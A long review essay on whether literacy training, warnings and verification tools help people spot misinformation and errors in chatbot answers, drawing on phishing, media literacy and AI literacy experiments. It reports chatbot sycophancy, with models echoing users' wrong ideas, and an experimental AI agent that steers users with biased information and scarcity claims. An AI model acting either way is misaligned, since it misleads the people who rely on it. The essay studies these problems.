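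The true effect may be much smaller. Fewer than 1% of the people polled responded, and those who had chosen to watch half of a video about manipulation were probably more interested in the subject than the comparison group. Instagram doesn't let advertisers assign users to groups at random, so the researchers used birth months to decide who would not see the video. People also only had to name a technique, not judge whether a headline was true. Google's Jigsaw unit, which has promoted such videos widely, funded this study and helped fund the booster experiments.

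Before the 2024 European elections, another campaign reached more than 120 million YouTube users. Moonshot, a company that worked on it, estimates in its report *Building Resilience to Misinformation in Europe* that the campaign helped over 1.5 million voters recognise manipulation. That is about one in 80 of those reached, which is useful for a cheap advertisement but far short of helping nearly everyone.

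### Phishing training as a test of taught vigilance

Employers have been trying for years to teach staff to be vigilant about phishing emails, which trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password. Many organisations send their staff harmless imitations and show a page of advice to anyone who clicks. Researchers can therefore observe what people do at work when they don't know they are being tested.

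Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed an experiment with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large American medical centre. The centre ran eight monthly phishing tests in 2023, using ten different emails, and randomly assigned each employee to one of five groups. In four groups, employees who clicked a link saw a training page, which was either general or about the email that had fooled them, and either plain text or an interactive exercise. In the fifth group, they saw only an error message.

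On average, employees in the training groups had a click rate 1.7 percentage points lower than those who got the error message. Click rates differed far more between emails. Fewer than 2% of employees clicked on a message about resetting their Outlook password, but 31% clicked on one about a new vacation policy. The four trained groups clicked on the vacation email at rates of 30% to 32%, about the same as the untrained group. By the end, 56% of all employees had clicked at least once.

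Most of the employees had barely looked at the training. Over half of visits to the training pages ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of the sessions. Those who finished an interactive exercise were later 19% less likely to click than those who started one and gave up, but people who finish exercises may be more careful anyway.

The centre also required a longer online security course every year. Employees who had completed it in the past month clicked about as often as those who had last taken it more than a year before. The course may have had no effect, or an effect that vanished within weeks. It could also have had a lasting benefit, which this comparison would miss because every employee had to take the course. But that seems unlikely, because in the earlier studies Ho and colleagues review, the benefits of security training disappeared after one to five months.

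Other large trials have also been discouraging. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) found that voluntary training after a click did not help employees avoid later phishing emails and may have made them more susceptible. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain and colleagues, 2024) found a small benefit, but employees who only received an email warning them about the consequences of failing again did just as well, so the benefit seems to have come more from the reminder than from the lesson. *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025), a large-scale reproduction, again found training ineffective. By contrast, Schöni, Roch and colleagues (2025) reported that people became better at detecting phishing emails after training. These results are compatible if people can learn to spot phishing when they are looking for it but seldom look for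 it while working.

Chatbot users have a similar problem. They see many good answers for every bad one, they are usually trying to get something else done, and nobody tells them when to be suspicious. Their task is harder in some ways. A phishing email may come from an odd address, whereas a hallucination often has no visible flaw. Employees can also avoid harm by ignoring an email, but chatbot users want an answer to their question.

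In other ways the comparison is unfair to literacy training. Criminals design phishing emails to defeat people's defences, while most hallucinations are accidents. The San Diego training amounted to a few seconds on a web page, so its results do not show that six hours with a teacher, as in Bihar, would fail. An employee who clicks may still notice that something is wrong before typing a password, just as a chatbot user may accept an answer at first and check it before acting. The hospital experiment also did not measure whether trained employees ignored more genuine emails, which would be like rejecting correct answers.

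The experiment mainly shows what happens when an organisation gives brief training to people who did not ask for it. Ho and colleagues suggest that employers might do better to spend on technical protections, such as password managers that fill in a password only on the correct site. These tools protect employees who notice nothing wrong, much as a more truthful model helps users who would not have checked its answers.

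### Who would pay, teach and attend

The Bihar course cost about $4.84 per pupil. Amar and colleagues estimate that it could cost less than $1 if ordinary schoolteachers taught it and the calculation left out one-off expenses such as writing the curriculum. But they had avoided ordinary schoolteachers because many in Bihar are overburdened or absent. Nobody has tested the cheaper version, which might work less well.

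OpenAI reports 1.2 billion users. Teaching them all at $4.84 each would cost about $5.8 billion, and more where wages are higher than in India. Recruiting enough teachers could be harder than raising the money. The course takes six hours for each class of 20 to 25 pupils, which is about one hour of teaching for every four pupils, or some 300 million hours for all those users. Schools could spread this over many years by teaching each new group of teenagers, but adults would remain untrained in the meantime.

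The gains among parents in Bihar suggest that training can reach some adults through their children at school. This would not help people without children at school, and the researchers could reliably detect the parents' improvement only on health claims, the subject of the handouts. John Marshall, a political scientist at Columbia University, told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that the two main obstacles are teaching adults who have left school and persuading governments to adopt the course when their own politicians create misinformation or benefit from it.

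Employers can reach some adults by making training compulsory, although the San Diego employees show that compulsory attendance does not guarantee attention. Advertisements reach many more people, but the people who watch them are those who are already interested. If each user had an independent 12% chance of watching at least half of any such advertisement, about 1.4% would watch at least half of both a first video and its booster. In practice, the same interested people would probably watch both, and the rest would watch neither.

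Courses can also favour people who are easier to reach. Pupils in Bihar had to volunteer and give up time after school, and only 53% attended all four sessions. The researchers found no consistent differences by income, caste, religion or party in how much participants benefited, which suggests that the main difficulty is getting people into the classroom. But pupils whose families needed them to work may never have signed up, so the experiment provides little evidence about how to help them.

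Everyone who received training might need regular reminders. Maertens and colleagues think that repeated boosters could eventually slow forgetting, as repetition does in other kinds of learning, but their longest experiments lasted about a month. The Bihar results show benefits for four months without a booster. None of these results shows whether either approach would protect people for several years.

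### Whether skills go out of date

A lesson can also stop applying while a person still remembers it, most likely if it taught them what errors look like. A pupil who learned to spot AI errors by looking for invented references would miss a false claim that links to a real page that doesn't support it. The form of a deception can matter a lot. Among the San Diego emails, the most persuasive had a click rate 29 percentage points higher than the least persuasive, a difference about 17 times the average benefit of training.

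Lessons about how often models are wrong can also leave people with too little trust in models that have since improved. Someone who learned that chatbots are bad at arithmetic may keep rejecting correct calculations long after developers have fixed the problem. Better models would then increase underreliance among the people who had learned the lesson best.

Habits such as looking for an independent source should last longer, because they don't depend on what a particular falsehood looks like. The Bihar pupils' success with political stories suggests that people can apply general skills to unfamiliar material. But the pupils were tested four months after the course, on claims made by people rather than AI. Even general methods sometimes need changing, as Caulfield decided when he redrafted SIFT for AI. To find out how quickly skills become outdated, researchers would have to train people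 once, then test them on answers from several generations of models, comparing them each time with an untrained group.

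## Does training help people judge answers from AI?

Nearly all the training described so far dealt with news, health rumours, social media posts or scam emails written by people. Researchers have begun to test lessons about AI, but their experiments are small and short. The evidence that these lessons changed how people used a chatbot is clearer than the evidence that they helped people tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

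### Why skills learned on news may not carry over

Media literacy lessons teach people to use clues that a chatbot's answer usually lacks, such as a publisher to look up. Someone who doubts a newspaper report can check whether rival papers have the story, but no other outlet covers an answer that a chatbot wrote for one person. Inoculation videos teach people to notice emotional language, but a chatbot can give a wrong medicine dose in the same calm tone as a right one. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus goes through the strategies people use with familiar sources and argues that chatbots present a new challenge.

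Fluent wording also hides errors. Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence* uses the word "epistemia" for the mistake of treating plausible language as a sign of truth. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) found that people evaluating AI answers relied more on surface features as the tasks became denser, so they missed wrong answers that were well-formed.

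A chatbot's conversational manner may make its answers harder to judge. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar. The more conversational a chatbot was, the less people applied their usual prejudice that machines lack intuition and judgement, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong". Reminding people in a lesson that they are dealing with a machine may therefore have less effect, because the conversation makes them forget it.

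### A short text for Estonian pupils

*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) tested a lesson about ChatGPT itself on 36 final-year high school pupils in Estonia. Nineteen pupils, chosen at random, read a text on how ChatGPT works, what its limitations are and how to use it wisely, with screenshots of real hallucinations. They took 4.3 minutes on average to read it. The other 17 read only a general introduction.

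All the pupils then did eight maths puzzles, each with an answer from GPT-4o. The researchers had picked four right answers and four wrong ones that looked trustworthy at first. In one puzzle, Emma, Ivi, Rita and Siiri are 3, 8, 12 and 14 years old in some order. Siiri's and Emma's ages add up to a multiple of five, and so do Siiri's and Rita's. The task is to find the sum of Siiri's and Ivi's ages. Siiri must be 12, which leaves 14 for Ivi, so the answer is 26. GPT-4o's working included a six-year-old, although nobody in the puzzle is six, but 21 of the 36 pupils accepted its answer.

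There was no evidence that reading the training text helped pupils tell right answers from wrong ones. Pupils who had read it accepted 48.7% of the wrong answers, compared with 55.9% for pupils who had not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also rejected 36.8% of the right answers, compared with 19.1% for the untrained pupils, a statistically significant difference. Untrained pupils accepted right answers more often than wrong ones by 25 percentage points, and trained pupils by only 14. The signal detection measure of discernment, d′, was about 0.73 without training and 0.37 with it.

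Puppart and Aru find the result hard to explain, because a general distrust of ChatGPT should have made pupils reject more wrong answers as well. But with only 36 pupils, the experiment could have missed an equal rise in suspicion of right and wrong answers. The averages and spreads they report are compatible with anything from a 27-point fall in acceptance of wrong answers to a 13-point rise, and with a rise of 2 to 33 points in rejection of right answers.

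The design may also exaggerate the harm of doubt. Pupils first said whether they would use ChatGPT's answer. Those who refused then chose from four other options, so a pupil who wanted to solve the puzzle herself before deciding counted as rejecting ChatGPT's answer, even if it was right. At home, she might have reached the same answer and accepted it.

Even when pupils rejected a wrong answer, they often failed to choose the right one. Across both groups, they chose correctly after 22 of 69 such rejections (32%), compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

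Training worked better in earlier experiments, according to Puppart and Aru. In one by Morrill and Noetel, a five-minute text about AI reduced both overreliance and underreliance. In another, by Chiang and Yin, a short text warned people that a system performed worse on unfamiliar data, and overreliance fell. People may treat the simulated systems in such experiments differently from ChatGPT. Chiang and Yin's warning also told people when to be suspicious, which is more useful than a reminder that AI makes mistakes.

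### How the error rate changes the result

The cost of added suspicion depends on how often the model is wrong. Half of the answers in the Estonian experiment were wrong, because the researchers chose them that way. By the averages above, training prevented 7.2 out of every 100 acceptances that pupils could wrongly have made, and added 17.7 rejections for every 100 right answers. If 50 out of 100 answers are wrong, that gives

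50 × 0.072 = 3.6 fewer wrong answers accepted

50 × 0.177 = 8.9 more right answers rejected.

The table repeats the calculation for more accurate models, assuming that pupils would react to each answer in the same way.

| Wrong answers per 100 | Fewer wrong answers accepted | More right answers rejected | Extra rejections for each false acceptance prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.6 | 8.9 | 2.5 |
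| 10 | 0.7 | 15.9 | 22 |
| 1 | 0.07 | 17.5 | 244 |

If accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one did equal harm, the text would be worth reading only if more than 71% of answers were wrong. If one answer in ten were wrong, accepting a wrong answer would have to be at least 22 times as harmful as rejecting a right one for the text to be worth reading. That could be true for questions about medicine doses, but hardly for questions about film release dates. Current models are closer to the second case than the first, since GPT-5.6 Sol was wrong about 14% of the time in the fact-checking test by Agarwal and colleagues.

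These figures come from 36 pupils, so a larger trial could overturn them. At the favourable end of both ranges, training would lead people to accept 2.7 fewer wrong answers and reject 2.2 more right ones per 100 answers, even if only one answer in ten were wrong.

### Warnings about AI errors

A warning can avoid this drawback. Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, showed 419 people material that was genuine or contained a minor or major hallucination. A warning about hallucinations lowered belief in the hallucinated material but not in the genuine material, so people distinguished the two better. A warning beside the answer may be easier to use than a text people read beforehand, but it has to appear with every answer.

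*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) reports that messages about the risks lowered people's trust in AI health information by 0.45 standard deviations, and that messages written specifically about health lowered it further. But on average, people became no more confident about when to rely on AI. Those who knew more about AI gained confidence in their decisions, while those who knew less mostly just lost trust. If a public campaign had the same effect, the people who most needed help would trust AI less without learning which answers to doubt. The study measured trust and confidence, though, so it doesn't show whether anyone's decisions got better or worse.

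### A two-hour workshop in a French school

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) tested a longer lesson that included practice. The 116 pupils, aged 13 to 15, came from one French middle school; 76 had attended a two-hour workshop on how language models work and fail, and 40 had not. In the workshop, small groups predicted whether a prompt would produce a satisfactory answer, tried it, evaluated the answer, and revised the prompt if necessary.

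Two days later, each pupil used a chatbot to help solve six science problems. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts left out important information, so they tended to produce vague or incomplete answers. The researchers did not tell the pupils this.

| | No workshop | Workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted an incomplete prompt | 66.7% | 51.5% |
| Accepted a complete prompt | 79.2% | 74.4% (not a significant difference) |
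| Asked a follow-up question after accepting an incomplete prompt | 27.9% | 59.2% |
| Average score for final answers, out of 20 | 10.3 | 11.4 |

The workshop pupils also distinguished more sharply between the chatbot's answers to complete and incomplete prompts when judging whether those answers were correct. Unlike the Estonian pupils, they didn't become significantly more likely to reject what was good. When they replaced a complete prompt with their own, their work was no worse, whereas pupils without the workshop scored about four points lower after doing so. The practice seems to have taught them what a prompt needs to contain as well as when to be dissatisfied.

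The improvement in discernment is less certain. Clerc and colleagues used d′ to measure how well pupils could tell complete prompts from incomplete ones. It was 0.53 with the workshop and 0.28 without, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers suggest that the workshop mainly helped pupils act on problems they had noticed.

Other explanations are possible. The school's timetable determined which classes had the workshop, so those classes may have been better at science to begin with. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test, and the researchers left out 19 who did not finish it. The workshop did not teach pupils to check facts against outside sources, and the test did not measure whether they did. A pupil can get a fuller and better answer from a chatbot that still contains false statements.

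### Training against sycophancy

Asking the chatbot more questions works badly if it adopts the user's mistakes. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) tested whether people could learn to avoid it. Their 60 participants, who were 50 years old on average and had little experience with chatbots, ranked items in imaginary survival situations. They first ranked the items alone, then discussed their ranking with GPT-4o and gave a final one. The researchers compared the rankings with experts' rankings.

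Everyone did two tasks, watched two training videos, and did two more tasks. The first video introduced AI and sycophancy. Then 28 people watched a video with general advice on writing clear prompts, while the other 32 watched one that taught them to keep their own assumptions out of prompts, request criticism and ask for evidence. For example, someone following the second group's advice would ask which country has the most forest per inhabitant instead of asking whether it is French Guiana.

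The special training partly worked. Compared with the general advice, it reduced the odds that the AI would put a user's wrong item in the same place on its own list by about 74%. But the AI was just as likely to include the wrong item somewhere on the list. The more of a user's errors the AI repeated, the worse the user's final ranking tended to be. People who had the special training did not produce more accurate final rankings than the others.

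Koyuturk and colleagues suggest that a model may repeat a user's wrong idea because words that appear in a conversation become more likely to appear again, and that this may have little to do with pleasing the user. If so, users could reduce the problem by starting a new conversation and leaving out their guess, but they can't always do this when they want comments on their own work.

The experiment could not compare training with no training, because both groups learned about sycophancy. It was also too small to reliably detect a modest gain in accuracy. Some of the fall in copying might have happened anyway, because before the videos, users' rankings of wrong items in the special-training group had matched the AI's unusually closely.

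### Playing the part of a language model

In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) taught people how a language model works by having them act as one. Their online tutorial, LLMimic, takes about 15 minutes. Players first predict the next word in a text, then imitate sample answers to questions, and finally choose which of two acceptable responses would earn a higher reward. These steps are simplified versions of the stages of chatbot training. The tutorial also shows how models use emotion and personal details to persuade.

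The researchers randomly assigned 274 American adults to play LLMimic or watch a video on the history of AI. Each person then talked to an AI agent that tried to persuade them to donate to charity, give it money for no particular reason, or book a hotel it was promoting. Nobody paid real money. Playing LLMimic led to 42% lower odds of being persuaded. If the agents persuaded half of the video group, they would persuade about 37% of those who played. The result was barely statistically significant, and the true reduction in the odds could be as small as 4%.

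Resisting persuasion is different from recognising a false statement. Persuasion also fell in the charity case, where a charity can ask for money without saying anything untrue. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the tutorial may make people resist persuasion in general, which would also make good advice, such as encouragement to exercise, less effective.

The researchers see signs of discernment in how players rated the hotel agent, which they judged more truthful than video-watchers did. But that agent was steering people towards particular hotels, and the researchers' own analysis found that it often used biased information and claims of scarcity, so players may have rated it too highly. The tutorial also raised people's ratings of their own AI literacy, but those ratings did not predict who resisted, so it is unclear what made the difference.

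### How long the benefits last

None of these four training experiments measured effects beyond two days. Clerc and colleagues tested people two days after the lesson, and the other three experiments tested them in the same session. Clerc and colleagues call for longer studies, as do Fan and colleagues. In the news experiments, the German lessons in lateral reading had no clear effect after two weeks, while the Bihar course still had one after four months, so the effects of an AI lesson might or might not last.

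A trial that could settle whether training helps would need hundreds of people in each group and a test several weeks after the training. It would have to count both the right answers people reject and the wrong ones they accept, and errors would have to be about as rare as they are in current models. If one answer in ten is wrong, a person who judges 20 answers sees only two wrong ones, so researchers would need many more people or answers than if half were wrong.

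### Overconfidence among AI-literate users

Learning about AI could also make people too sure of themselves. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* describes *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*, a paper by Daniela Fernandes, Robin Welsch and colleagues. They asked 246 people to use AI to solve 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test, then estimate their scores. Participants scored three points higher than a comparison population but overestimated their scores by four points on average. Those with higher AI literacy judged their performance less accurately. A second study with 452 people had similar results.

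The researchers measured the AI literacy people already had, so this does not show that AI lessons cause overconfidence. According to Neuroscience News, the most overconfident were those who considered themselves AI-literate. Someone who generally overrates their abilities would probably overrate both their knowledge of AI and their test score. The French workshop study also gives reason to distrust self-ratings, because pupils' answers to a questionnaire about AI barely correlated with how well they did.

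By contrast, Puppart and Aru cite an experiment in which clinicians who were "not at all familiar" with machine learning were seven times more likely to choose a treatment in line with an AI's recommendation than those who were "extremely familiar" with it. Familiarity may make people defer less to AI but also make them too confident in the work they do with it.

Wrong advice can raise confidence as well. PCWPlus' *A téves AI-tanácsoktól háromszor pontatlanabbak lettek az emberek* reports on five experiments in which 3,132 people answered hard questions about visual details in films, such as the team's shirt colour in *Bend It Like Beckham*. With wrong advice from AI, people were right a third as often and more than twice as confident. But people do not always overrate themselves after using AI. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted their scores on a six-question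 final test, and every group guessed too low on average, including the group that had used AI without any special help. Feedback meant to make people reflect on their own thinking did not make their predictions significantly more accurate.

Even people who write about AI for a living can fail to catch its errors. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) reports that *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI reshapes reality, contained several invented or misattributed quotations. Earlier that year, a journalist who covered AI lost his job for publishing quotations that an AI had made up. Both writers presumably knew that chatbots invent quotations, so a rule that somebody must look up every quotation before publication would probably have helped them more than another lesson on how models work.

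## Do people check AI answers when they can?

Either of the writers who published invented quotations could have caught them with a search. Many people who get a false answer from a chatbot could catch it too, since AI answers often come with links and people can easily run a search themselves. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* reports that Google has argued in a legal dispute that people can verify false claims in its AI Overviews at the source. Records of what people click are better evidence of how often they do this than surveys, which measure how often people say they do.

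### Logged clicks on Google

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analysed the browsing of 900 US adults who had agreed to install a tracking app. In March 2025 they made 68,879 different Google searches, 18% of which produced an AI summary. People clicked on a source cited in the summary in 1% of visits to results pages that had a summary. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary.

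The 1% may be slightly too low. Pew counted only the first three links in each summary, and it collected the summaries by repeating the searches in April, when some may have cited different pages from the ones users originally saw. Even so, it is unlikely that people commonly click the links.

Google may also show summaries mainly for questions that need little further reading. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) accounted for the length and wording of each search and for each person's usual behaviour in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*. People were still less likely to click on a result when a summary appeared, though the gap was narrower for longer searches. The researchers didn't control who saw a summary, so they can't show that the summaries caused the difference.

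Clicks are only a rough sign of checking, because people may click to read more, and those who doubt a summary may run a second search instead of following its links. Even if every click on a cited source or an ordinary result had been a check, people would have checked in only about 9% of visits to pages with a summary, not counting second searches.

### What people say they do

People report much more clicking than this. In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey of six countries, 33% of those who had seen AI search answers in the past week said they always or often clicked through to the sources, and another 37% said they sometimes did. If the 33% had followed a link from only one summary in four, they alone would have produced clicks on about 8% of summaries. The two studies covered different populations, and some respondents may have been thinking of ordinary search results, but people probably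 also overestimate how often they click.

The large studies on chatbots rely on self-reports. In 2026, the Reuters Institute asked people in 27 markets how often they clicked through to original news sources. The results differ greatly depending on whether they include people who don't use chatbots for news.

| Always or often click through from | Share of all respondents | Share of those who use it for news |
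|---|---|---|
| AI chatbots | 4% | 42% |
| Search engines | 19% | 44% |
| Social media | 17% | 36% |

Only 9% of people in these markets use chatbots for news. Amy Ross Arguedas, a researcher on the project, explains in the Reuters Institute's *Our podcast* (2026) that this is the main reason the 4% figure is so low. Those who do use chatbots for news say they click through to sources about as often as people who use search engines. But The Decoder reported the 4% under the heading "Almost nobody clicks through to original sources".

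The Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026) advises caution in comparing the groups of users, because 38% of those who get news from chatbots are "news lovers", compared with 22% of all respondents. They may therefore be unusually keen to read the original story. Clicking was less common in a British survey by Ipsos, in which only one in four ChatGPT users said they clicked through to links (Reeves, 2026, *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*). The research was for a publishers' trade body, which has an interest in the subject.

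Some of these clicks are attempts to check. According to The Decoder, 44% of chatbot users who click through do so to verify the news and 43% to find out about the source. The most common reason, at 51%, is to get more detail.

In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 undergraduates to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots and recorded how they used the references. The students were most active with ChatGPT, where they hovered over references about 22% of the time and clicked on them about 12% of the time. They were still mostly satisfied with the answers. Twelve students can't represent the public, but these students opened few of the sources even though they had been asked to judge accuracy.

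### Tracking people who were free to check

Counting clicks on an answer's own links can miss most of the checking people do. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, participants opened many ordinary web pages, but the chatbot had linked to only 1% of them. People who wanted to check an answer usually searched for themselves.

The 199 participants answered six questions with the chatbot's answers already on the screen. Three of those answers, chosen at random, were wrong. One question was which single man-eating animal had killed the most people. The right answer was the Champawat tigress, which lived in Nepal and northern India in the late 19th century. The chatbot's wrong answer was a mosquito, which kills by spreading disease and doesn't eat people.

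Participants could send the chatbot more messages, press a button that opened a Google search, or use any other website or chatbot. They earned a small bonus for accuracy. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited, which is more reliable than asking them afterwards.

Most participants either always checked or never did. On non-AI websites, 82 looked something up for all six questions, 63 for none, and 54 for only some. Yet when asked how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, 115 described checking only under certain conditions. The counts are not fully comparable, because participants could also have checked with another chatbot, but many seem to have been less selective than they thought.

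People were about as likely to open an outside page to check the chatbot's answer when it was right as when it was wrong. They were more likely to check when they thought the question was hard for the chatbot. But this impression was a poor guide, because they were also more likely to reject correct answers when they had it.

Trust in chatbots was a much stronger predictor. A participant whose trust was one standard deviation higher had about 93% lower odds of opening a non-AI page. More trusting participants were also more likely to send the chatbot further messages, so some were asking it to confirm answers it may have gotten wrong. However, the researchers measured trust after the task, so some people may have reported less trust because they had already checked and found mistakes.

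The researchers measured chatbot literacy by asking people how familiar they were with seven terms, such as "token" and "hallucination". When the chatbot was wrong, participants who scored one standard deviation higher had about 50% higher odds of choosing the right answer, but they were not significantly more likely to check. Yazan and colleagues suggest that literacy helps people evaluate what they find without making them look more often. If so, teaching chatbot literacy could help people who already check but do little for the 63 participants who never opened an ordinary web page.

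The number of non-AI pages people visited did not predict whether they answered correctly. This doesn't prove that checking is useless, because the researchers did not randomly assign people to check. If people opened more pages when they were struggling with a question, their lower chance of answering correctly could have hidden a benefit of checking.

People probably checked answers more often in the experiment than they would in ordinary life. The questions were difficult, the search button was on the page, and participants knew that the extension was recording them and had nothing else to finish. Most people who began the survey quit when they learned they had to install the extension, so those who stayed may not be typical.

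### Why people skip the check

Checking takes effort, and people have much less reason to do it when an answer seems good enough. When the Reuters Institute asked people why they trusted AI search answers, many mentioned speed and convenience, and one said the answer was "usually close to what I'm looking for". Yazan and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people answering medical questions checked facts significantly less when they had access to AI.

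Interviews give some idea of when people overcome this reluctance. For *Where Information Comes From*, researchers at the Center for News, Technology and Innovation watched people in the United States and India use chatbots and interviewed them about it. Interviewees verified an answer when it contradicted what they already thought or when a mistake would have serious consequences. Several looked up legal rights and procedures on official websites, for example.

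The second habit is sensible because it puts effort where mistakes do the most harm. The first leaves people exposed to any error that fits their beliefs, and it works only for people who already know something about the subject. One interviewee noticed that a chatbot had listed last year's college football games, but someone new to the sport might have made plans based on that list.

Links can also make people feel they don't need to check. Many interviewees took them as proof that an answer was accurate. They opened the list of sources or hovered over the links, recognised some respectable names, and assumed the answer matched those pages. One American said there was no need to check because "you can always double check if you want to". CNTI did not count how many people thought this way, because it chose interviewees for variety and so could not estimate how common each habit was.

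*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) found a similar effect in an experiment where 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own. Different groups got answers with no citations, one or five. Some participants got relevant web pages as citations, while others got citations taken at random from the answers to other people's questions. People trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, and one citation raised trust about as much as five. They trusted random citations less than relevant ones.

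Participants could hover over a citation to see its web address, but they did so for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations, or about 10%. Even that figure overstates how often they checked answers, because an address doesn't show whether the page supports the answer. When participants did look at random citations, they trusted the answer no more than one without citations. An irrelevant link could therefore make a false answer more credible to people who didn't look at the link.

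People who looked at citations also tended to trust the answers less, which fits the finding of Yazan and colleagues. In the Reuters Institute's survey, however, 46% of people who trusted AI search answers said they always or often clicked through, compared with 20% of those who distrusted them. The people who trusted the answers may have clicked to read more about something they already accepted, or they may have come to trust the answers because the pages they opened had supported them.

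A chatbot's tone can also affect whether people accept its wrong answers. Yazan and colleagues randomly gave some participants a warm chatbot, which began its answers with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. Warmth did not change how often people checked, but when the chatbot was wrong, those with the warm version had about twice the odds of agreeing with it. Only seven participants mentioned the chatbot's tone when they explained their decisions, so most may not have noticed its influence.

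### Putting a check beside the answer

Liao and Sundar's experiment on conversational chatbots also tested whether an easy way to verify answers could counteract the effect of the chatbot's style. As McVerry reports, they told 477 people that they were testing a new AI health assistant. Each person sent it one prompt from a list and received false information, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. People found the false information more credible when the chatbot was highly conversational.

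Some participants saw a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect. Others had a button that let them see whether evidence supported the answer, and some of them had to click it. The rest had no way to verify the answer within the system. When clicking was optional, nearly half did it. In the citation experiment, a similar share of the people who saw citations (42%) hovered over at least one, but they had ten answers to check instead of one.

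Only people who clicked a verification button came to trust the system less. The warning icon alone did not lower trust, whereas the warnings that Nahar and colleagues tested had reduced belief in hallucinations. A more explicit warning may work better than an icon. The button's effect is also hard to isolate, because people who chose to click it may already have been suspicious.

These participants judged a single answer from an unfamiliar product, and a button next to it reminded them it might be wrong. People who saw the same button beside every answer for months might learn to ignore it.

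### Automation complacency

Research on aircraft and industrial control systems suggests that people will check a reliable machine less as they get used to it. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), by the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, reviews decades of such research. In one 1993 experiment, by Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, people using a simplified flight simulator had to keep a target centred and manage fuel while an automated system dealt with engine faults. They also had to notice when the automation occasionally missed a fault.

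When the automation's reliability stayed constant, people caught about a third of its failures. When its reliability kept switching between high and low, they caught about 82%, apparently because the unpredictability kept them watching. They caught nearly all the failures when monitoring the engines was their only job, so they missed failures because they had moved their attention to tasks that seemed to need it, not because the failures were hard to see.

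Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice does not remove it. They also concluded that training and instructions do not reliably prevent automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice without looking for evidence against it. In a small experiment by Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Manzey (2008), people who had seen a diagnostic system make mistakes during training later checked its advice more thoroughly than people who had not, but their checks were still incomplete.

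A pilot may have only seconds to notice a fault, while a chatbot user can take time to examine an answer. But many people use chatbots while doing other work, which is when complacency was worst in the simulator. A course might therefore do more good by letting people discover errors in answers they had accepted than by telling them that chatbots make mistakes.

### Missing rare errors

People who are looking for something also miss it more often when it is rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to find tools in cluttered images, a task similar to screening luggage at an airport. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did.

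Later experiments by Wolfe's group traced most of this to response bias. People could still tell the images apart, but after seeing so many without a target they needed stronger evidence before reporting one. Several attempts to correct the bias failed, but interrupting the search with short practice sessions worked. In these sessions, targets were common and people learned at once whether they had been right. They then did better for a while when targets became rare again.

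The same bias could affect someone comparing chatbot answers with sources. After 50 answers that match, a reader may glance at the next source and assume it matches too. Practice sessions with many planted errors might keep readers alert, but the effect of one session probably wouldn't last, since Wolfe's participants needed repeated ones. The comparison is limited because a tool is visible in the image, while a hallucination may be impossible to detect without opening another page.

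People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, but fewer errors still get past them when the model is more accurate. Suppose people compare 1,000 answers with sources and miss errors at the rates Wolfe and colleagues found. They would miss 35 errors if 500 answers were wrong, but only three if ten were wrong.

### Whether people check less as models improve

There is little direct evidence that better chatbots lead people to check less. None of the chatbot experiments above was designed to vary how often the chatbot was wrong. Yazan and colleagues found that people who used chatbots more often also trusted them more, and that more trusting people checked less. Regular use of a mostly accurate chatbot could have produced that trust, or people who already trusted chatbots may have used them more.

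In their experiment, participants whose first answer from the chatbot was right did not check the web significantly less than those whose first answer was wrong. If anything, they checked slightly more. But one answer gives people far less experience with a chatbot than months of use would.

Checking less would sometimes be reasonable. In the earlier example of a $5 check that could prevent a $200 loss, checking was worthwhile only if more than one answer in 40 was wrong, so a user could sensibly stop checking if the error rate fell from one in ten to one in 100. Complacency means checking less than the error rate and the stakes justify.

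Users may find it hard to judge when they have reached that point, because an error they don't notice looks like a right answer. Suppose a chatbot is wrong 10% of the time, and a user checks one answer in 20 and catches three-quarters of the errors in the answers she checks. She will notice fewer than four of the 100 errors in every 1,000 answers. The chatbot will seem far more accurate than it is, which gives her a reason to check even less. Even noticing errors may not stop people from using chatbots. Well over half of CNTI's interviewees said they had received inaccurate information from a chatbot at least once, and they kept using chatbots.

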